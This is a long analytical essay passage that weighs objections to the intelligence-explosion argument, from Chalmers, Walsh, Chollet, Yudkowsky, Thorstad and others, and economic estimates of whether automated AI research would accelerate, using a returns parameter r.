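Chalmers makes the correlation an explicit premise. His restatement of the argument replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is some ability we care about, such as doing science, and a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. His example of G is programming. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and the proportion holds from one generation to the next, then programming ability explodes, and so does H.

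The connection between G and H can be loose. Suppose that H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold. If G grows by 10 per cent per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in step with G. G and H don't have to belong to the same machine either. A machine that was superb at programming but knew little biology might still create a system that was good at biology.

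Nobody has shown that these connections exist. Chalmers calls the extent to which cognitive capacities go together "a substantive open question". He thinks scientific ability is more likely than the capacity for happiness to rise with a self-amplifying capacity. He suspects that enough abilities would rise to make an explosion interesting, but gives little evidence for this. Programming ability could explode while political judgement, for example, stayed roughly where it was.

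The same problem arises within AI research, which requires many different skills. A machine could be far better than people at writing code but worse at choosing which experiment to run. People would then have to choose the experiments, which would limit the pace of research however quickly the machine wrote code. This difficulty is more serious than the one Kelly raised, and researchers can study it one skill at a time. The objection that intelligence has many dimensions does not refute the loop, but how far the relevant skills improve together is still disputed.

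### Walsh's fast-thinking dog

The AI researcher Toby Walsh expects machines to exceed human intelligence but doubts that runaway growth will follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argues that speed is not the same as intelligence. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not replace.

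Walsh is right that a dog can't play chess at any speed, but the loop starts with machines that can already do research, and a researcher who thinks faster gets more done. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. The example exaggerates what speed can do, since much of those five years went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium. It still shows that speed could matter a great deal even if the quality of thought didn't improve. Training is also less of an obstacle for software, because developers can train one copy and then duplicate it.

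### Chollet and the no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, published an essay against the intelligence explosion in November 2017. It was originally titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but his website now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". Yudkowsky quoted it at length and answered it point by point in a 2017 reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

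Chollet argues that general intelligence doesn't exist, and he cites as proof the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method does better than chance when you average its results over all possible problems. He infers that intelligence only makes sense in relation to a specific problem, and that octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are but not intelligent in general.

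The theorem is true, and coin flips show why. Three flips can produce eight sequences. If all eight are equally likely, after two heads the third flip is as likely to be tails as heads, and no method of prediction can do better than guessing. The same would be true after a thousand heads in a row, so nobody could learn from experience in a world where every sequence of events was equally likely.

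Yudkowsky's reply is that we don't live in such a world. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip will be heads is

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of heads. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. After a thousand heads in a row, it gives 99.9 per cent, while someone who considers all sequences equally likely still says 50 per cent.

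Some methods work in more kinds of environment than others. The table shows the probability that each of four predictors would give to heads on the next flip after different results.

| Predictor | After 73 heads, 27 tails | After 7 heads, 93 tails | After heads-tails-tails, four times over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 8% | 36% |
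| A person who looks for patterns | about 73% | about 7% | close to 100% |

The predictor that always gives 73 per cent is excellent for one coin and useless for the others. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin but misses the repeating pattern that a person sees. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the far end of this range. It is an ideal method that no real computer could carry out, which considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours those from short programs.

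The drawback of this generality is small. If the coin lands heads in 90 of 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives the whole sequence about 700 trillion times the probability that the 50 per cent predictor gives it. Its worst case is a sequence with exactly 50 heads, which gets about an eighth of the probability that the 50 per cent predictor gives it. Laplace's rule can only raise the probability of some sequences by lowering that of others, but the sequences it favours have a pattern, and the real world produces patterns much more often than chance would.

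The theorem therefore doesn't support Chollet's conclusion, and the objection is invalid. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people can solve a much wider range of problems than octopuses can, including how to walk on the Moon. So it doesn't rule out a machine that can solve a wider range of problems than people can.

### Octopus bodies and human upbringings

Chollet's other main argument is that intelligence depends on its situation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he says it arises from a brain, a body and an environment together. In his essay, he asks what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubts it would survive more than a few days. He also says that children who grow up without human contact never develop human intelligence. On this view, improving a machine's "brain" would achieve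 little on its own, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience but says that Chollet has not shown that it needs a lot. He compares the part of the brain that controls movement to a version of Laplace's rule that starts with a count of 72 heads and 26 tails. The rule initially gives heads a 73 per cent chance, just as a human brain starts out with a bias towards controlling hands. He says that after another thousand flips it could still learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. That is too optimistic, because its estimate would still be about 13 per cent by then, and it would need about 6,500 flips to get below 8 per cent. Strong built-in expectations can make learning much slower, which helps Chollet's case, but they don't prevent it.

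Chalmers answers critics who emphasise bodies and culture by arguing that engineers can provide both if machines need them. They can give a machine a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems, or they can use a simulated environment. Language models already learn a large amount of human culture from their training text, so they are not much like a child who grows up alone in the wild.

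Chollet also argues from exceptional people. If brains determined how well we solve problems, he writes, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are too similar for us to learn much from this. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and he could not have had a complex new ability that most people lack. If an ability required ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build the ability up.

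The cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that humans can't. Chollet's inference from exceptional people to machines has the same fault. Pointing this out answers his argument against powerful machines, but isn't an argument for them. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently large and fast mind could solve protein folding or "eat the stock market", but he offers these only as possibilities that Chollet hasn't ruled out.

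### What AlphaGo Zero shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the board game Go. Human players inherit a huge body of recorded games and learn as children from stronger players. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned from human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself and was far better than any human within three days. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake people in the same way at reasoning or scientific investigation.

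One reason is that Go is unusually easy to practise. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Practice games are quick to run, and each has a clear winner, so a program can generate as much accurate feedback as it needs. Biologists have no perfect simulator of a cell. A machine that practised biology only by arguing with itself could become very good at winning arguments without learning anything true about cells. Yudkowsky says that human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", but people could correct their mistakes by checking their ideas against the physical world.

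AI research falls somewhere between Go and biology in how easily researchers can test ideas. They find out fairly quickly whether an idea has worked, because a program runs or crashes and a newly trained model gets a score on a test. But high scores don't always mean that a model is useful, and large experiments cost far more than a game of Go.

AlphaGo Zero became better at Go but not at designing Go programs, and DeepMind's engineers designed its learning method, so it was not a small-scale intelligence explosion either. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it involved nothing he would call a self-improving "seed AI". He describes recursive self-improvement as only one input into the broader question of how quickly AI systems gain capability.

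Chollet relies on a general rule that the best human performance shows the limit of what a single mind can do, and the program refutes it by counterexample. But the program doesn't show that machines can teach themselves any skill, because success at a game with perfect feedback is weak evidence for skills where the feedback is poor.

### Consciousness and Gödel's theorem

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could reproduce human behaviour and still have no mind or intelligence. Chalmers sets this argument aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. If a machine designs a better AI system, the loop of improvement continues whether or not the machine experiences anything. Someone who objects that machines can't be conscious has therefore misread the argument for an intelligence explosion. Whether machines can be conscious matters much more to other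 questions, such as whether a computer copy of your brain would be you.

The objection has more force for someone who believes that a non-physical mind influences what the brain does. If engineers couldn't reproduce that influence, machines might never be able to do everything that people do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical. He sees little evidence for this form, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. The objection becomes less plausible as machines do more kinds of research work, since each kind they do evidently doesn't require a non-physical mind.

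Other critics appeal to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are more sophisticated than any machine, because a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true while a machine following the rules can't prove it. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows the rules are consistent. People can't normally establish that for a very complicated set of rules, least of all for the rules of their own thinking.

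The physicist Roger Penrose also believes that human thought goes beyond computation, and he attributes this to quantum processes in the brain. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes, and that the argument for an explosion doesn't require AI to run on an ordinary computer. Gödel's theorem also doesn't show that machines couldn't do AI research. Researchers write and test programs, and they have never needed to prove every truth of arithmetic. Even if people had the special insight that Lucas describes, critics would still have to show that AI research depends on it.

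### Whether a designer can exceed itself

Selmer Bringsjord, a commentator on Chalmers's paper, used the theory of computation to argue that machines can never reach superintelligence by designing better machines. An ordinary computer can't create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can, and he took superintelligence to require such a machine. Chalmers replied that there is plenty of room for improvement among ordinary computers. If human brains belong to that class, so do the brains of mice and apes, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was close to the top of it. If human brains belong to a higher class, some natural process must make that possible, and engineers might be able to use it too.

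The popular version of this objection is that nothing can make something smarter than itself. The standard counterexample is evolution, which produced human intelligence without being intelligent. Another is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which plays far better than the people who built it.

Evolution doesn't show that creating intelligence is easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their commentary that intelligent life might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, and anyone wondering how easily it evolves would still be living on one of them. Chalmers agreed that worries like this weaken his argument from evolution, and relied mainly on brain emulation instead. But even if evolution was extremely unlikely to produce intelligence, the fact that it did refutes the claim that nothing can produce an intelligence greater than its own.

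The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who observes that people with IQs of 130 or 160 have never managed to raise someone else's IQ from 70 to 100. That should be easier than creating a genius. His point is fair about brains, which nobody designed and surgeons can't rebuild. But AI systems are easier to work with than brains. Researchers regularly produce more capable ones, and a machine researcher would take over that job.

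Chollet's version is that no person could build a superhuman AI alone, because that will take a whole civilisation, and so no AI will be able to build a better one alone either. Yudkowsky objects that single machines have already surpassed everything civilisation had worked out about chess and Go. A more direct reply is that a company could run thousands of copies of an artificial researcher, and they would start with the books, software and computers that civilisation has already produced.

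Exceeding your maker is not enough for an explosion, however. Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in the audience at Berkeley suggested to him. Suppose we teach a "superteacher", who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of what teachers do, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Nobody expects this to happen, even though pupils often surpass their teachers. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the brain limits what teaching can achieve. The form of Good's argument doesn't show that designing AI is different, so the argument needs a separate reason to think it is.

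### Why human level matters

Walsh also asks why the human level should be the point at which runaway growth begins. Human intelligence covers a range, and defenders rarely say whether a machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Walsh expects us to learn from AI that human intelligence is nothing special, just as we learned from Copernicus that the universe doesn't revolve around us and from Darwin that we are not very different from the apes.

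The human level matters because humans currently do AI research. If another species did it, the threshold would be that species' level. Muehlhauser and Salamon, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, say the change begins with an AI that has a "better-than-human capacity for AI design". An AI that only matched the people who work on AI could be enough, since developers could then add researchers by buying computers instead of waiting for people to grow up and train. This also answers Walsh's question about average and exceptional people, because the comparison is with working AI researchers.

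The threshold need not be sharp. A machine slightly worse than a human researcher but much cheaper could still speed up the work, and machines could match people at programming years before they match them at choosing experiments.

Walsh considers a related defence, that humans are special because only we are intelligent enough to design new intelligence. He replies that this assumes what it sets out to prove, that we are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process. He adds that even a superhuman machine might not be enough to start it. Once machines match AI researchers, they could take over the work, but whether progress would then speed up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

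### Training a successor

Popular accounts often describe a program that opens its own source code, makes itself cleverer and repeats the process. Walsh's definition of the singularity similarly requires a machine that can redesign itself. He thinks one of the strongest objections to this is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve the way you learn it. Deep learning made computers much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve deep learning themselves, because that ability did nothing to help. People also find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better at learning, and average IQ scores have risen by only about three points per decade.

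This is a good argument about speech recognition, because doing AI research doesn't involve recognizing speech. It is much weaker for programming, because a system that programs well can work on the software that trains AI systems. The comparison with people also supports the opposite conclusion. People have barely changed their own brains, but they have greatly improved machine learning within a few decades. An artificial researcher could likewise improve its successors without changing itself.

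It also wouldn't have to understand itself completely, though Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's commentators, claimed it would. Chalmers points out that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a very different route from human intelligence, so using them doesn't require a full theory of how minds work.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself describes current AI poorly. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and very little of it is in the code that runs the model. To get a better model, developers typically change the data, training method or model size and train again. They use existing models to write some of the code, produce examples for the new model to learn from and grade its answers, but the existing models themselves don't change.

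This is already partial recursive self-improvement, with people doing the rest of the work. The machines' share can grow one task at a time, so the loop may not begin on any particular day. Each new model also has to be trained and tested, which takes time and computing power even if machines do all the thinking.

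## Diminishing returns and the condition for acceleration

A machine that can train its successor starts the loop, but the loop may not accelerate. Researchers find the easy improvements first. If the later ones are hard enough, each generation will take longer than the last to produce its successor, even though it is more capable. This is the most serious objection to the argument for an intelligence explosion, and critics have made it in several forms that need different answers.

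### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. Their main example was the brain. They said understanding its structure was "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011), because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

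Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI by 2045 would need the right software as well as the hardware. To get that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in time would require science to accelerate massively. They supposed that a singularity "might one day occur", as quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, but expected it to take a very long time.

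In this form, the complexity brake slows human scientists working towards human-level AI. It is therefore an objection to the first premise of Chalmers's argument, that such AI will be built, and not to the loop in which AI systems design better successors. The objection has also weakened since 2011, because engineers trained language models on text without first working out how the brain handles language.

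Kurzweil (2011) replied about a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since the article cited only his 2001 essay and ignored arguments in the book. Even if that is fair, it doesn't answer the argument about the brake. The 2001 essay comes closer, because it holds that each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next. Scientists would then have better instruments for studying a brain that turned out to be more complicated. Progress would speed up if the tools improved faster than the difficulty grew, and slow down if they didn't. A general law of progress can't determine which would happen in a particular field.

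Walsh suggests that diminishing returns could limit self-improvement itself. AI systems might improve continually, perhaps even exponentially, and still gain little intelligence, because the problems they must solve to become more intelligent might get harder even faster. He notes that some people think theoretical physics is already in this position. This version of the argument does apply to machines, but Walsh offers it as a possibility and doesn't measure either rate.

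### Shrinking gains and intractable problems

Walsh also gives a numerical version of the objection, similar to Chalmers's example of halving gains. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, the system will never more than double its intelligence, however quickly the generations follow one another.

Halving is only one way for gains to shrink. Suppose a system starts at 100 and gains 50, 33, 25, 20 and so on (100 divided by 2, 3, 4, 5...). Each gain is smaller than the last, but the total has no limit. The system passes 200 after three generations and reaches 1,000 after about 12,000. Reaching 1,000 would take longer than recorded history at one generation a year, but less than a year and a half at one an hour. Both patterns are diminishing returns, so we can't tell from diminishing returns alone whether an explosion is possible.

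Walsh also argues from the theory of computation. The work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that faster computers barely help. If an exhaustive search through n items takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case of them. Walsh acknowledges that most of these results concern the worst case, and that AI often uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to get round them, but he replies that there are limits on how good heuristics can be.

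The same theorems apply to human researchers, who have nevertheless made AI much better. An intelligence explosion would require machines to find better training methods faster than people do, which is possible without solving the hardest cases of every problem. The objection therefore doesn't prove that an explosion can't happen, but it does show how returns could be very poor. Nobody has shown that each improvement in AI requires searching twice as many possibilities as the last, but if it did, working a thousand times faster would get researchers only ten improvements further.

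### Thorstad's case for scepticism

David Thorstad makes the fullest case from diminishing returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easy discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad attributes the difficulty to the problems that remain rather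 than to the researchers' ability, which is his answer to defenders who might say that machines will be better researchers than people. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the quantities engineers have improved. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. As with Felten's chess ratings, this result depends partly on the choice of scale. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that has grown exponentially, and says they have not yet supplied a plausible one. At least one candidate now exists, the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how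 long the task takes a skilled person. But a system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at designing AI.

His remaining reasons include bottlenecks, physical limits, and the burden of proof. He holds that an extraordinary claim, which he defines as one with a low prior probability, needs extraordinary evidence. He thinks the singularity hypothesis is extraordinary because it requires very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.

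This rightly puts the burden of proof on Good, who said "unquestionably", and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought the passage to superintelligence would very likely take between minutes and years. It is too hard on Chalmers. Thorstad points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and he considers such growth often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers allows decades, so it would be fast enough for him. If defenders fail to meet the burden of proof, their claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. Thorstad says that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". To show that the claim is false, he would need to establish that returns diminish too quickly for the loop to accelerate, not just that they diminish.

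Thorstad's criticisms of particular defenders are more successful. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The comparison also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also unclear whether Turing's computer could design anything, as the next step of the argument requires.

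Bostrom's argument, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad accepts that three of them describe plausible improvements: engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, train a system on more data, or run it on more hardware. But nothing shows that these gains would continue all the way to superintelligence. Thorstad says the other two mostly restate the hope that an explosion will happen: that a single clever insight might be enough, and that a system might start to improve itself quickly once its general reasoning was good enough.

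To get an explosion from the formula, Bostrom also supposes that recalcitrance falls in proportion as the system improves. He bases this on capacity doubling about every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law combined with better software, and assumes that people achieved this with roughly constant effort. Thorstad rightly replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also points out that more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence.

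### How returns can diminish while progress speeds up

Defenders and critics tend to make opposite mistakes about returns. Defenders argue that because more intelligent systems would design better systems, each step up would be easier than the last, but the next step may have become harder by more than the designer has improved. Critics argue that progress can't accelerate because returns diminish, which overlooks that the number of researchers can grow too. Suppose that every fish you take from Thorstad's pond brings in enough money to hire another angler. The fish get harder to catch, but the catch still speeds up if the number of anglers grows faster than the difficulty.

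In 2013, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asked about the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement you get when you use an improvement in thinking to make better minds. Part of his evidence was that natural selection kept favouring larger brains in our ancestors for millions of years, which it would not have done if each increase had brought almost no benefit. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level, but it doesn't measure the return on reinvestment, because a larger brain helped our ancestors survive without helping evolution design the next one.

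Economists measure diminishing returns in AI research with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the cumulative research put into it. Software is twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the computing power. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. If cumulative research had also doubled nine and a half times, r would be 1.

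If r is instead 2, doubling the total amount of research doubles efficiency twice, so one doubling of efficiency requires the total to grow by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. The next doubling requires the same percentage growth from a larger total, so it takes about 41 per cent more new research than the one before. For any value of r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.

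Now let machines do the research, and make two assumptions. The hardware stays fixed, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to the efficiency of the software, for instance because the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. After each doubling, research goes twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts with a first doubling of 12 months.

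| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

Returns diminish in every row, since each doubling needs more research than the last, but progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. Thorstad is right that a small decline in productivity compounds, but the number of researchers compounds too. When r is 2, the eleventh doubling needs 32 times as much research as the first, but research is by then 1,024 times as fast, so the doubling takes 1/32 as long, or about 11 days.

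Growth is hyperbolic for any r above 1. At r = 2, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months but, as with chips, this is not a prediction. At r = 0.5, efficiency grows in a straight line. Small changes in r near 1 have large effects. For example, moving r from 1.2 to 0.8 makes ten doublings take four times as long.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of rapid progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, expects each automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human, because it works ten times as fast and never stops. Suppose that r is only 0.5, that human researchers had been doubling efficiency once a year, and that research effort suddenly rose fiftyfold. The next doubling would take about a week, the one after that two weeks, then a month. After a year, the software would be about fifty times as efficient, and progress would be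 back to roughly one doubling a year. Patel's figure supports a large jump, assuming that nothing else slows the researchers, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself.

### When the threshold is not 1

The threshold for r is 1 only if doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research. More generally, progress accelerates when each doubling of efficiency speeds up research by a larger factor than it increases the research needed for the next doubling. If doubling efficiency produced only 41 per cent more research, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

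There are reasons to expect less than a doubling. Software that takes less compute to train doesn't always take less to run, and twice as many researchers may not get twice as much done. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little to the agents' ability to solve harder ones. He says that experiments so far show much smaller gains than models of an intelligence explosion assume, though he would like more data. But artificial researchers might become more capable as well as more numerous, which would increase the gains.

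Acceleration is easier if hardware is not held fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by the economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models two feedback loops. In one, several fields of research make one another more productive, and in the other, higher economic output pays for more research. The paper finds that automation can offset diminishing returns through the two loops together. But raising money and building factories is slower than improving software, so a loop that depends on them would take longer to speed up.

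The general form of the condition also avoids the problem of scales that Felten's critics raised about chess ratings. It compares software efficiency with the amount of research done, and intelligence is only a step between them. Cunningham and colleagues note that changing the scale for capability makes one link in the loop look stronger and the next look weaker by the same factor, so the loop's overall strength doesn't change.

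### What other fields show

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. As New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* explains, the paper divides research spending in a field by researchers' wages to get the effective number of researchers, meaning the number the money could hire, and compares this with the rate of progress. For chips, progress held steady at about 35 per cent a year while the effective number of researchers grew nearly twentyfold after 1971. For corn and soybeans, yields rose steadily while research effort grew sixfold on a broad definition and more than twentyfold on a narrow one.

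The results aren't uniform, as cotton and wheat yields both grew steadily for long periods with roughly constant research. The paper still concludes that "everywhere we look" ideas are getting harder to find, a line quoted in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

The figures for chips, which critics of the intelligence explosion often cite, imply a high value of r. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites amounts to just over four doublings. Dividing the transistor doublings by the effort doublings gives an r of about 5. Each doubling of transistors took only about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before.

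Computer chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, are a field where returns diminish slowly. If each doubling of chip capacity had made chip research even 15 per cent faster, progress would have accelerated without any more people or money. This doesn't show that AI software has similar returns. Crop yields have come nowhere near doubling 21 times in half a century, so r for crops must be far lower. The drug figures can't be converted into r, because a count of new medicines doesn't measure how much better medicine has become.

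Economists also disagree about whether the general decline is real. *Ovoce poznání je na dosah*, a commentary in the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz, reports a study of US patents from 1977 to 2016 by Teresa Fort of Dartmouth College and colleagues. They found that research spending had become more productive when measured by patents, including patents for breakthrough inventions, and that patents raised firms' sales per employee. On this view, good ideas are still plentiful but fail to spread through the economy. Patents are an uncertain measure, because a patent granted in 2016 may not represent as much progress as one granted in 1977. Measuring by economic growth can instead understate research productivity, because growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research.

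### Estimates for AI software

For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how past software progress affects later progress. One is a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI. The other is a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Both estimate that progress would not accelerate if research effort stayed the same.

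This can look like a refutation of the intelligence explosion, but holding research effort constant removes the feedback from better AI to more research. The usual equation for software progress makes this clear:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

Here A is software efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and φ describes whether past progress makes new improvements easier or harder to find. The two studies find that φ is below 1, but acceleration depends on r, which equals λ/(1 − φ). If λ is 1, φ = 0.5 gives an r of 2, and φ = −1 gives an r of 0.5. Both values of φ are consistent with the finding, but only the first leads to acceleration.

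Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method that works when progress is roughly steady. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, and they estimate that research staff and computing power for experiments also grow about threefold a year. This gives an r of 1, which is exactly the threshold in the table.

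That result is very uncertain. The estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold for the whole training process. If research growth is kept at threefold, r ranges from about 0.4 to 2.1, which covers nearly the whole table. Laboratories don't publish how they divide their research budgets, so the growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they think the share is still small. Counting it would raise the growth of research effort and so lower r.

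They then drop the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, and ask how much more useful each new model would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, a gain of that size would have to double research effort for progress to keep pace with the rising difficulty, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would accelerate if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

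They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The authors think the true figure is lower, because the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate and because faster engineering raises total research output by less than it speeds up the engineers. They therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

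But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If all the gain had come in the last eight points, it would now be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. The authors believe the return has been increasing and don't rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon. It could also fall again later. For instance, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already uses half of their capacity, AI researchers can improve it at most twofold, however many work on it.

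The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) are more sceptical. Noahpinion reports their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The rising cost alone is weak evidence against an explosion, because cost also rose with each doubling of chip capacity, where r was about 5. The likelihood of an explosion depends on how fast the cost rises compared with what better AI adds to the research.

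These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The studies for Epoch AI and Forethought find that past progress alone isn't enough for acceleration, Garicano and Imas measure progress per dollar, and Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop. Spending includes the cost of computing power, so a study that counts dollars can find a faster rise in effort, and lower returns, than one that counts staff. Researchers also disagree about how fast software has improved, because they usually infer it from the progress that extra computing power doesn't explain. Estimates for the whole loop also vary. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 9 per cent against 15 implies that less than a doubling would be enough.

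Whether diminishing returns will prevent acceleration is still disputed. The estimates that cover the whole loop put it below the threshold today, but they don't show that it will stay there as AI takes over more of the research. Past data can't settle this, because people did nearly all of the research they cover.

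## Compute, experiments and the physical world as bottlenecks

Doubling the number of artificial researchers doubles the amount of research only if they have everything else they need. AI research also requires computing power for experiments, data for training, and time for both to finish running. If the supply of these doesn't grow, extra researchers may add very little, even when plenty of good ideas remain.

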